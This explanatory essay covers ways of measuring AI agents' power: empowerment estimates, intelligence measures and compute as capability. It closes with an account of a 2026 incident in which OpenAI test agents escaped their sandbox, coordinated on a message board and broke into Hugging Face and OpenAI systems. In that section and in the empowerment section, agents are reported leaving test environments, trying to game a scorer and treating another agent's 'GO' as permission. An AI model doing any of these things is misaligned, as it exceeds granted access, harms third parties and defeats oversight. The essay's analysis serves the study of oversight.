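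There are infinitely many environments, so the formula can't weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. An intelligent agent should similarly expect simple patterns.

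On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it plays only chess. A program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher because it can learn a little in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience and plans for the best expected reward.

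Universal intelligence leaves out access, much as standard POWER leaves out skill. Giving the company's agent a payment account doesn't change its score, because the score already sums over environments with and without such an account.

### The choice of weights

The shortest description of an environment depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Any such machine can imitate another with a translation program, so switching machines lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the choice of machine hardly matters for predicting a sequence, because it changes the number of errors only by a constant. But a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

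The two branches show why this matters. The agent that knows outcomes 1, 2 and 5 scores 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right. Suppose another agent knows only outcomes 1, 3, 4 and 5, so it scores 1/2 on the left and 3/4 on the right. If the left branch has weight w and the right has weight 1 − w, their averages are

1/2 + w/6 and 3/4 − w/4.

The first agent ranks higher only if w is above 0.6, and w could be above or below that value depending on the reference machine.

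Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the general measure has this problem, and they call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". One proposed solution allows only "natural" machines, such as those that some standard machine can simulate with a short translator. But someone then has to choose the standard machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer by requiring that any suitable class of machines not allow arbitrary weights, which excludes some machines without choosing one.

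The weights also make complicated environments almost irrelevant. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. An office with suppliers, a bank and an inbox surely takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent's skill at office work has almost no direct effect on its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

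Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate the score exactly. No program can find the shortest description of every environment, because some candidate programs run for ever and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore propose an approximation for practical tests. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which relates intelligence to energy use, replaces the infinite sum with a finite one:

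I(π) = w₁P₁(π) + … + wₙPₙ(π).

Each P is the agent's performance on one task, from 0 to 1, and each w is a weight. This measure is computable, but it is an ordinary weighted benchmark, so evaluators again have to choose the tasks and weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the original measure more loosely, as a hypothetical scale from human-level AI to AIXI whose thresholds needn't be precise.

### Estimating empowerment from behaviour

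Empowerment is usually defined by assuming an ideal choice of actions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* uses the agent's actual behaviour instead. Its measure, "effective empowerment", is how much knowing the agent's action helps predict a later state when the current state is already known, averaged over the situations the agent gets into.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner estimate an agent's empowerment from text logs. They train a program to distinguish later observations in a run from random observations from other runs. The program does this once with only the current observation and once with the agent's action as well. The more the action helps, the higher the estimate. In small text games where they could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values.

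The agent's limits affect the score. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The rules and available moves stayed the same, so standard empowerment would not have changed.

They then tested four older models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of realistic websites. On three of the four types of site, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with how well the agents did their tasks. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page. Across all the sites the correlation was only 0.39, though simple measures of variety in behaviour correlated more weakly, at 0.16 or less.

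A customer-service test showed another weakness of the measure. For airline tasks, three versions of the Qwen2.5 model had empowerment scores of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 in order of size, which matched their order of performance. For retail tasks, which the models almost always failed, the smaller models had higher empowerment. These models made up many different invalid commands and got many different error messages, which the measure counted as influence.

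In another case, a high empowerment score accompanied poor task performance for a more worrying reason. On a copy of Reddit, one Qwen model left the test environment in 40% of its runs and visited outside websites, including the real Reddit. This raised its empowerment but didn't help with its tasks. The score was a useful warning for an auditor who wants to know what an agent can reach, even though it was misleading as a measure of usefulness.

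Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could detect an agent gaining access. They changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative score also shows error in the approximation.

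This is promising for monitoring because nobody had to label logging in as important. But the program learned from runs on the same site, many of which included successful logins, so it might not recognise a route to access that no agent had yet used.

Effective empowerment also does not reliably distinguish control from randomness. Suppose people ask an agent at the desk to open the ledger half the time and the inbox half the time. If the agent always obeys, it has 1 bit of effective empowerment. An agent that ignores the request and picks at random also has 1 bit, because its choice still determines which page opens. An agent that reliably pursues a single goal always opens the same page and has 0 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note more generally that maximising this kind of information requires randomness, which an agent pursuing a goal tends to avoid. Evaluators therefore need to give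 the agent many different goals and check separately whether it achieves them.

### The power that people keep

Researchers use similar measures to study whether AI takes power away from people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, the user it helps and a bystander on a 5-by-5 grid with boxes and walls. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to infer and support the user's goal. They compared the bystander's empowerment over three steps when the assistant was trained and when it acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment, with 100 layouts for each type of assistant.

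| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander planned the same way throughout, so these losses came from its situation. They depended heavily on the assistant's objective and did not simply increase with the assistant's abilities. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant trained to infer goals froze the bystander to stop its movements, which the assistant treated as interference.

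Using a random assistant as the baseline affects what counts as a loss of power. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never moves the box that blocks the way. A random assistant would sometimes move it, so the trained one counts as taking power away from the bystander despite doing nothing to them. If the baseline were no assistant at all, the bystander might have lost nothing.

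Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals that the person could attain. With their suggested settings, it is

log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²),

where each C is the chance that the person would attain one possible goal if they pursued it, reduced for delay. Someone who can attain any of four goals with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only 80% of the time, this falls to log₂ 2.56, or about 1.36 bits. Squaring the chances favours reliability, so four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits, while two certain ones give 1 bit.

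The chances come from a model of how people really behave, so the result includes human limits. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), describes people as acting partly from habit and partly from imperfect planning. It also assumes people expect an AI system to take the worst action its commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham chose that assumption to give the system a reason to make commitments, and say it isn't meant to be realistic. Someone who only wanted to measure people's power would need a more accurate model. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves testing to a companion paper.

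Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a calculation that works from a deployed system's logs. It needs p, the share of sessions in which users attain their goal, and q, the chance that a session would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. The quantity

p log₂ (p/q) + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/(1 − q))

is then a lower bound on how much the sessions reveal about what users wanted. Suppose there are four possible goals and each session satisfies one of them on average, so q is 0.25. If users succeed 90% of the time, the bound is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. It falls to 0.21 bits if they succeed half the time and to 0 if they do no better than chance.

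However, the bound rises to 0.42 bits if users never get what they want, because consistently wrong results also reveal something about their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a similar example of an interface that swaps its two options. The outcome reveals just as much about the user's goal as before, but the user's success rate falls from 90% to 0. A monitor should therefore track p as well. They also warn against rewarding an AI system for a good score, since that would corrupt the measurement.

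*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies disempowerment but doesn't measure power in this sense, because its definition concerns "outcomes, not capacities". If someone lets an AI write a public comment that misrepresents their views, it counts as disempowerment even though they could have written their own. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS doesn't count, although it reduces what the person could do if the GPS failed. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI could distort users' beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

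### Choosing a measure

The company would probably learn most from testing goals directly. It could list 50 tasks that somebody might want its agent to do, including harmful ones such as paying an unapproved supplier, and have the agent try each several times in a copy of its systems. The average success rate would be a practical estimate of POWER for limited agents, at least for those goals. If the company wanted to favour reliability, it could also use Heitzig and Potham's formula for an AI agent. The formula's total grows with the number of goals, so the company should compare agents only on the same list.

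Effective empowerment would be more useful for finding goals that the company had failed to list. If it rose suddenly when the agent opened an unfamiliar page, someone could investigate what the page allowed the agent to do. A low score would not show that the agent was safe, because an agent that consistently pursues one harmful goal may have almost no effective empowerment. Universal intelligence wouldn't help much, because it doesn't reflect this agent's accounts and permissions.

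Measured success rates can also be too low if the prompts are poor or the agent deliberately fails. To estimate what a more capable agent could do, the company could give the same accounts and goals to a stronger model or a human security expert. If either succeeded much more often, the company would know that upgrading the model alone could greatly increase the agent's power.

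## Whether speed, copies and runtime compute are capability or resources

The company could also make its agent more powerful without upgrading the model. It could run the same model on faster hardware, run 500 copies at the end of the financial year, or let it work on a problem for a day instead of ten minutes. Letting it work longer uses more runtime compute, the computing power used to run a trained model rather than train it.

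Authors disagree about whether more speed, copies or runtime compute increase a system's capability or only its resources. If a company has promised its insurer an audit whenever its system's capability increases, for example, the answer determines whether it must do one each time it rents more computers.

### Where different authors put them

Bostrom counts speed and number as forms of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, another of the reading group's guides to his book, a "speed superintelligence" can do what a human does, but faster. A "collective superintelligence" consists of many smaller intellects, and adding more of them or organising them better can improve it. A "quality superintelligence" can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, without necessarily being faster. Under these definitions, someone who rented enough computers could in principle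 create a superintelligence from ordinary minds without making any of them cleverer.

The words "in practice" matter because, with unlimited time, the difference between speed and quality starts to disappear. A person with a pencil could carry out every calculation inside a language model, but if the model needs a trillion calculations per word and the person does one a second, each word would take about 30,000 years.

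*The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, defines "powerful AI" by a list of properties that separates intelligence from speed and number of copies. One property is "pure intelligence" above that of a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Others are the interfaces that a human remote worker has, such as a keyboard and internet access, and the ability to work alone for days or weeks. Another is that the resources used to train the model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

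By this description, a single slow copy would be just as intelligent as each of the millions, but it wouldn't be what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He ties the number of copies to the hardware used for training, which makes sense for the developer, who already has that hardware. A thief who stole the weights would get the model but not the hardware to run millions of copies.

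Other definitions adjust for resources. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky defines intelligence roughly as the power to steer towards preferred outcomes, divided by the resources used. He measures that power in bits. A system exerts 10 bits if only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one it achieves. A program that needs 100 hours of computing to achieve that outcome is less intelligent by this definition than one that needs an hour.

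François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as efficiency at learning new skills. The resources in his main definition are prior knowledge and experience. He mentions computing power only as something a fuller measure might include, so his definition supports the general approach of judging ability relative to resources more than any particular view of compute.

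Efficiency is worth measuring to understand minds or save money, but it is a poor guide to danger. An inefficient system can still cause harm, for example by using $1 million of computing to break into a bank when less would have been enough.

### The vehicle fallacy

If compute is a resource, it is a mistake to measure an AI system's power by counting chips. Anthony Kenny distinguished a power from its vehicle, which is whatever gives a thing that power. For example, alcohol is the vehicle of whisky's power to make people drunk, but it isn't the power itself. In *Power* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss warned against the "vehicle fallacy" of equating power with the resources behind it.

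Ten thousand AI chips give their owner very little power if they sit in a warehouse without electricity. The same chips let the owner win at chess if they run a chess program, and might let the owner find flaws in half the world's software if they run thousands of copies of a capable agent.

Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that measuring power by resources is not a fallacy if one compares them with what other people have. His example is money, whose power depends on how it is distributed. A bidder with $1 million can buy anything at an auction where everyone else has $1,000, but very little where everyone else has $10 million.

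The reply works well for compute in a contest. Suppose an attacker's agents search a company's software for flaws while the company's own agents search for the same flaws to repair them. An attacker with 10,000 chips is in a strong position against a defender with 100 and a weak one against a defender with a million. This ratio is informative only if the two sides run similarly good models, however. Many tasks also have no opponent. The compute needed to prove a theorem doesn't depend on how much anyone else has, unless the aim is to prove it first.

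### Three tests

Three questions help to classify each factor: whether it comes with the model's weights, whether someone else can withdraw it without altering the model, and whether it changes which tasks the system can do or only how many it can do and how soon.

| Factor | Travels with the weights? | Can someone else withdraw it? | Changes which tasks are possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Yes | No | Yes |
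| Speed | Partly | Yes | Mainly when there is a deadline |
| Number of copies | No, though a cheaper model allows more | Yes | Sometimes |
| Runtime compute per task | No, though the skill to use it does | Yes | Often |

Moving a model's weights to another computer preserves only part of what determines its speed. The model's design determines how much calculation each word requires, and the hardware determines how long that calculation takes. If the company moved its agent to an old computer, the agent would write the same payment orders more slowly.

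Whether anyone can withdraw speed, copies or runtime compute depends on who controls the hardware. The company can slow its agent down, shut down 499 of the 500 copies or cap the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. It could do none of this to a stolen copy running on computers it doesn't control.

Speed usually affects only how soon a task gets done, but with a deadline it can determine whether the task gets done at all. If a bank's login code expires after 30 seconds, an agent that takes a minute to read the code can't log in, even though it has the necessary skill and access.

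Speed and copies look like resources, with some exceptions. Runtime compute is harder to classify because it is outside the model and an operator can take it away, but it often changes which tasks the model can do.

### A thousand copies or one fast one

The value of extra copies depends on how much of the work they can share. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up for a project of fixed size. If a share p of the work can be divided among N copies and the rest has to happen in sequence, the project finishes faster by a factor of

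1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

Suppose a project takes one copy 1,000 hours, and 90% of the work can be split among copies. A thousand copies finish those 900 hours of work in 54 minutes, but the other 100 hours take as long as before. The project therefore goes about 9.9 times as fast, and no number of copies can make it go more than 10 times as fast.

| Workers | Hours to finish |
|---|---|
| One copy | 1,000 |
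| 10 copies | 190 |
| 1,000 copies | 100.9 |
| One copy at ten times the speed | 100 |
| 1,000 copies at ten times the speed | 10.1 |

A single copy running ten times faster finishes slightly before a thousand copies at normal speed, because speed also shortens the part of the task that must be done in sequence. So speed and the number of copies are not interchangeable, even though more hardware can increase either.

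Speed has its own limit. Amodei notes that a fast system may have to wait for the physical world or for other software. If 20 of the 100 sequential hours consist of waiting for a supplier to reply, the thousand fast copies need about 28 hours instead of 10.

The law also assumes that the copies lose no time coordinating, which is optimistic. It treats the size of the project as fixed, and this often makes its estimate too pessimistic. If the company has 1,000 unrelated invoices to process, 1,000 copies can process them about 1,000 times faster than one. Amodei's list includes both copies that work on unrelated tasks and copies that collaborate as people do.

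Copies can also make a new task possible by giving the system more attempts. If one attempt at finding a software flaw succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Making more attempts helps only if each one has some chance of succeeding and something can recognise a success. It also helps less if the copies all make the same mistake than if their mistakes are independent. A hacker can easily recognise success by checking whether the server has opened, but someone who wants a good business plan may have to read and judge a hundred drafts.

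### Giving one task more compute

The strongest evidence that runtime compute affects what a model can do comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. It gave the models far more tokens than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers in each run. When a run became too long for a model's context window, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary.

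The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, between the largest budget that evaluators typically use and the budget in this study. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Increase in budget | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 times | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 78 times | 11.9 | 1.9 |
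| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 1.4 times | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 1.9 times | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 625 times | 0.3 | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. For TerminalBench, this is mostly because the typical budget was already close to the maximum they tried. Doubling the token budget helps nearly as much on TerminalBench as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when the tokens ran out. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference.

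The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is imprecise. The test had only 12 problems, so the gain amounts to about one and a half more problems solved, and it varied a great deal between models.

Some of the gain from extra compute may have come from guessing more often, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. In half of the runs, the model also received feedback from the software on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing more submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. The feedback is outside help, like a calculator in an arithmetic test, so much of the larger gain comes from the test setup, not the model. The other gains are better evidence of what the model itself can do, because the model produces the extra reasoning.

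For long tasks, a small token budget can completely hide a capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks, about 8% were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens.

AISI also measured each model's time horizon, defined here as how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on cyber tasks, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Evaluators who used only the smaller budget would have underestimated what the models could do with the larger one by a factor of about seven.

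One explanation is that longer tasks require more tokens. AISI combined 78 of its cyber tasks with 211 software tasks from METR and found the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need for the task, though with a lot of variation. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

Using more compute to raise a model's success rate soon becomes expensive. In earlier work on cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds 3 points, a model needs about 1,000 times as many tokens to gain 30. An operator who pays for the tokens may stop well before that, even if the model could have done better with more.

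How the tokens are divided also matters. Someone with 50 million tokens could use them for one long run or for twenty runs of 2.5 million each. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate runs helped most on the tests of medicine and expert knowledge, where the model only had to answer a question. They helped least where the model worked in a computer environment that saved its changes, presumably because each new run has to start again. Extra copies are therefore only a partial substitute for letting one copy continue.

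### Capability as a curve

AISI proposes describing capability as a curve that shows how performance rises with the compute budget. This resolves much of the difficulty, because the curve belongs to the model under a given setup, while the budget determines how far along the curve a particular deployment gets. If the company triples its agent's token limit, the agent moves further along the same curve, whereas installing a better model changes the curve itself.

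Newer models do have different curves. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs, which excludes single lucky guesses. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, which included a set of cyber tasks. They also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on five of the six, but used fewer tokens on only four. Newer models therefore improved mainly in what they could do with a large token budget, and less in how efficiently they used tokens.

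The number of tokens allowed in testing also affects forecasts. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Two forecasters testing the same models could therefore disagree about the pace of progress just because one allowed more tokens.

Curves don't always give a clear ranking. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. The ranking of two models may also depend on the budget, as it can on their tools.

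### How many agents the hardware can run

The world's capacity to run AI agents can grow quickly even if no model improves. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) estimates this growth from chip sales and an index of how well different chips run models. Over the same year, the chips' total computing power, measured in 8-bit calculations per second, grew only 2.6×, so each unit of computing power could do about 77% more agent work than a year before. Someone who counted only calculations per second would have committed the vehicle fallacy and underestimated the growth.

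Computing capacity is likely to keep growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents this hardware could support. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, to work out how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. With the most capable models, the agents could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. That would take about 33 million to 167 million agents, since each can work all 168 hours of the week.

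If the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less compute per copy, they could support about 1.9 billion agents, at least eleven times as many. The number of copies therefore depends on the model as well as the hardware. As *Counting AGIs* set out in 2024, it is the available compute divided by the compute each copy needs.

These estimates measure working hours, not useful work. Li and Bye point out that the quality of agents' work varies and that demand may not keep up with supply. By Amdahl's law, hundreds of millions of agents would also speed up work that splits into independent tasks, such as processing the world's invoices, much more than any single research project with long sequential steps.

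### Restricting compute from outside

Compute is separate from a model's weights, so a government can restrict it without changing the model. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Export controls already covered shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use such chips over the internet in data centres outside China. BIS (2026) said the rule brings controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

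According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

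Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among linked data centres, because BIS adds together the computing power of those centres. An operator may also need a licence later if it begins to serve such customers with chips it bought for another purpose. Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

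The same rule abolishes the export category for model weights, which BIS had created in January 2025 as part of a broader set of controls that it never enforced. US policy now focuses more on controlling the hardware that trains and runs models than on the models themselves. This is reasonable because files are easy to copy and large data centres are hard to hide.

The threshold has the weakness Morriss warned about, since it measures the vehicle. A customer just below it can run many more agents by switching to a model that needs less compute, and new chips may do more agent work for the same number of units. If agent work per unit kept rising by 77% a year, the threshold would allow about three times as much agent work after two years. BIS would have to lower it regularly to keep the permitted amount constant. But Dowding's point about relative resources helps the rule's defenders. If the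 aim is for American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, the permitted amount can grow as long as American capacity grows faster.

Compute can also turn into capability, because developers can use the same chips to train new models. A Chinese developer that loses access to a foreign data centre may run fewer copies today and release a weaker model next year. Capping the tokens that the developer's agent can use would not weaken later models, at least if nobody trains them on the agent's work.

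### Choosing a classification for a purpose

The right classification depends on the decision someone is making. A buyer comparing models should treat compute as a resource and give each model the same budget, ideally repeating the comparison at several budgets.

Someone assessing how dangerous a model could be should instead include all the compute that a likely attacker could afford. Testing with a small budget might show what a teenager could do with the model, but a government could spend thousands of times more. Because the cost of a token keeps falling, the estimate can change even if the model's weights don't, so evaluators would need to repeat the calculation from time to time.

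Control of a deployed system depends mainly on who can withdraw the compute. While a company controls the hardware, it can treat speed, copies and tokens as forms of access and limit them as it limits payments. Once a model's weights are public, a regulator has to assume that somebody will run many fast copies for a long time, and should judge the model by the upper end of its performance curve.

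The company could settle the question of the insurer's audits by giving its agent the same 50 test tasks with budgets of 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens, and then with one copy and with 100. If the larger budgets only let the agent finish more invoices, the insurer could treat extra compute as a change in volume. But if a budget of 100 million tokens let the agent get a payment through to an unapproved supplier, which it could never do with 10 million, raising the token limit would warrant the same audit as a new model.

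## Whether AI systems obtain access they were not given

More tokens and more copies can also help AI agents get access that nobody gave them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack shows that current AI systems can greatly expand their own access. It is less clear how much of this was due to their skill rather than to how OpenAI had set up the test.

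### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well AI models can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the "flag". On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the most its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer.

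The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents then took part in the attack.

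According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours, they went from initial access to one server to administrator-level control in several parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems, which set off the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test.

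If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that found the message board were at most 6% of them. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined it.

### What the agents had and what they got

| Factor | In the July attack |
|---|---|
| Access that OpenAI granted | A virtual computer, a shared service for installing software, long running times and large token budgets |
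| Access that the agents obtained | A channel to other agents, the internet, other people's login credentials, a cloud customer's test environment, and parts of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems |
| Skill | Finding flaws that nobody had known about, combining them and dividing up the work |
| Circumstances that helped | Tasks with no known solution, credentials that people had left exposed online, monitors that weren't running, and earlier warnings that didn't stop the tests for good |

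Some of these steps took much more skill than others. The agents could set up the message board with only the permissions they needed to install software, and they found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. Getting onto the internet and into Hugging Face's servers was harder because it depended on flaws that the software's makers had not discovered.

The message board also increased what the agents could do. METR thinks that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own task, because the results would help the others. The agents first obtained an affordance, the message board, which made them more capable as a group, and they then obtained further access. This is the kind of compounding that Bostrom and Yudkowsky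 expect, although it began with a service that OpenAI had provided.

### Why the agents attacked

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and only secondarily to steal answers. Many had already worked out their flags by a shortcut. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to also check whether they had used the intended flaw, which was impossible for some tasks. They aimed to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how to fool the scorer.

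The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Agents can evidently be skilled enough to break into a company while badly misunderstanding what they would gain from it.

To study motives, METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. When METR asked for each agent's main motive, it was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. By contrast, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names looking up solutions online as a primary driver.

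METR's numbers are rough because it did not check the classifications carefully, and it says the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled its staff. Whichever motive applied, though, the agents sought access to pass a test, so a strong tendency to finish tasks was enough to motivate them.

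The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had not authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead as if it now had permission. The first agent already had the affordance to run the code, but the second had no authority to permit it.

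A few agents refused to take part. Another agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and the reply was no. The agents' propensities therefore kept them from using at least one option that their access gave them.

### Three readings of the attack

People who think capability brings access can point to agents that regained access after OpenAI took it away. On 5 July, OpenAI took the software service offline after the agents' activity had crashed it. Staff then replaced the service, which wiped an earlier message board, and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had reached the internet again and built a new board by a different method.

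Hugging Face had more success when it revoked the agents' credentials on 13 July. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their logins had failed and waited. But the defenders had an easier task by then, because many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they stopped. The two cases suggest that removing one route of access does little to stop many persistent agents that still have other routes.

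The institutional reading is that OpenAI left too much accessible to the agents and reacted too slowly. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

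That estimate is for OpenAI's current monitors, and OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. Still, some of the remedies were simple. After the attack, OpenAI removed the software service from this test environment. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that least privilege required something like this from the start. But nobody knew about the flaws then, which is a problem for their view because the service looked much safer than it was.

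OpenAI gives a version of the third reading, describing a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. These conditions mostly explain why the agents kept looking for a workaround. The payment agent would be in a similar position if someone told it to pay an $8,000 invoice today while the manager was on holiday.

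There is good evidence that the tasks mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

An agent that solves its task quickly has less time to find a message board, which may explain part of the difference. The models and the software service were the same for both kinds of task, so neither can explain the difference.

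The word "rare" is harder to defend, because agents had also used improvised message boards in May and June, and the conditions tend to occur together. A company that wants to find the limits of what its models can do will give them very hard tasks, a lot of time and few safeguards, and will often train them to be persistent.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

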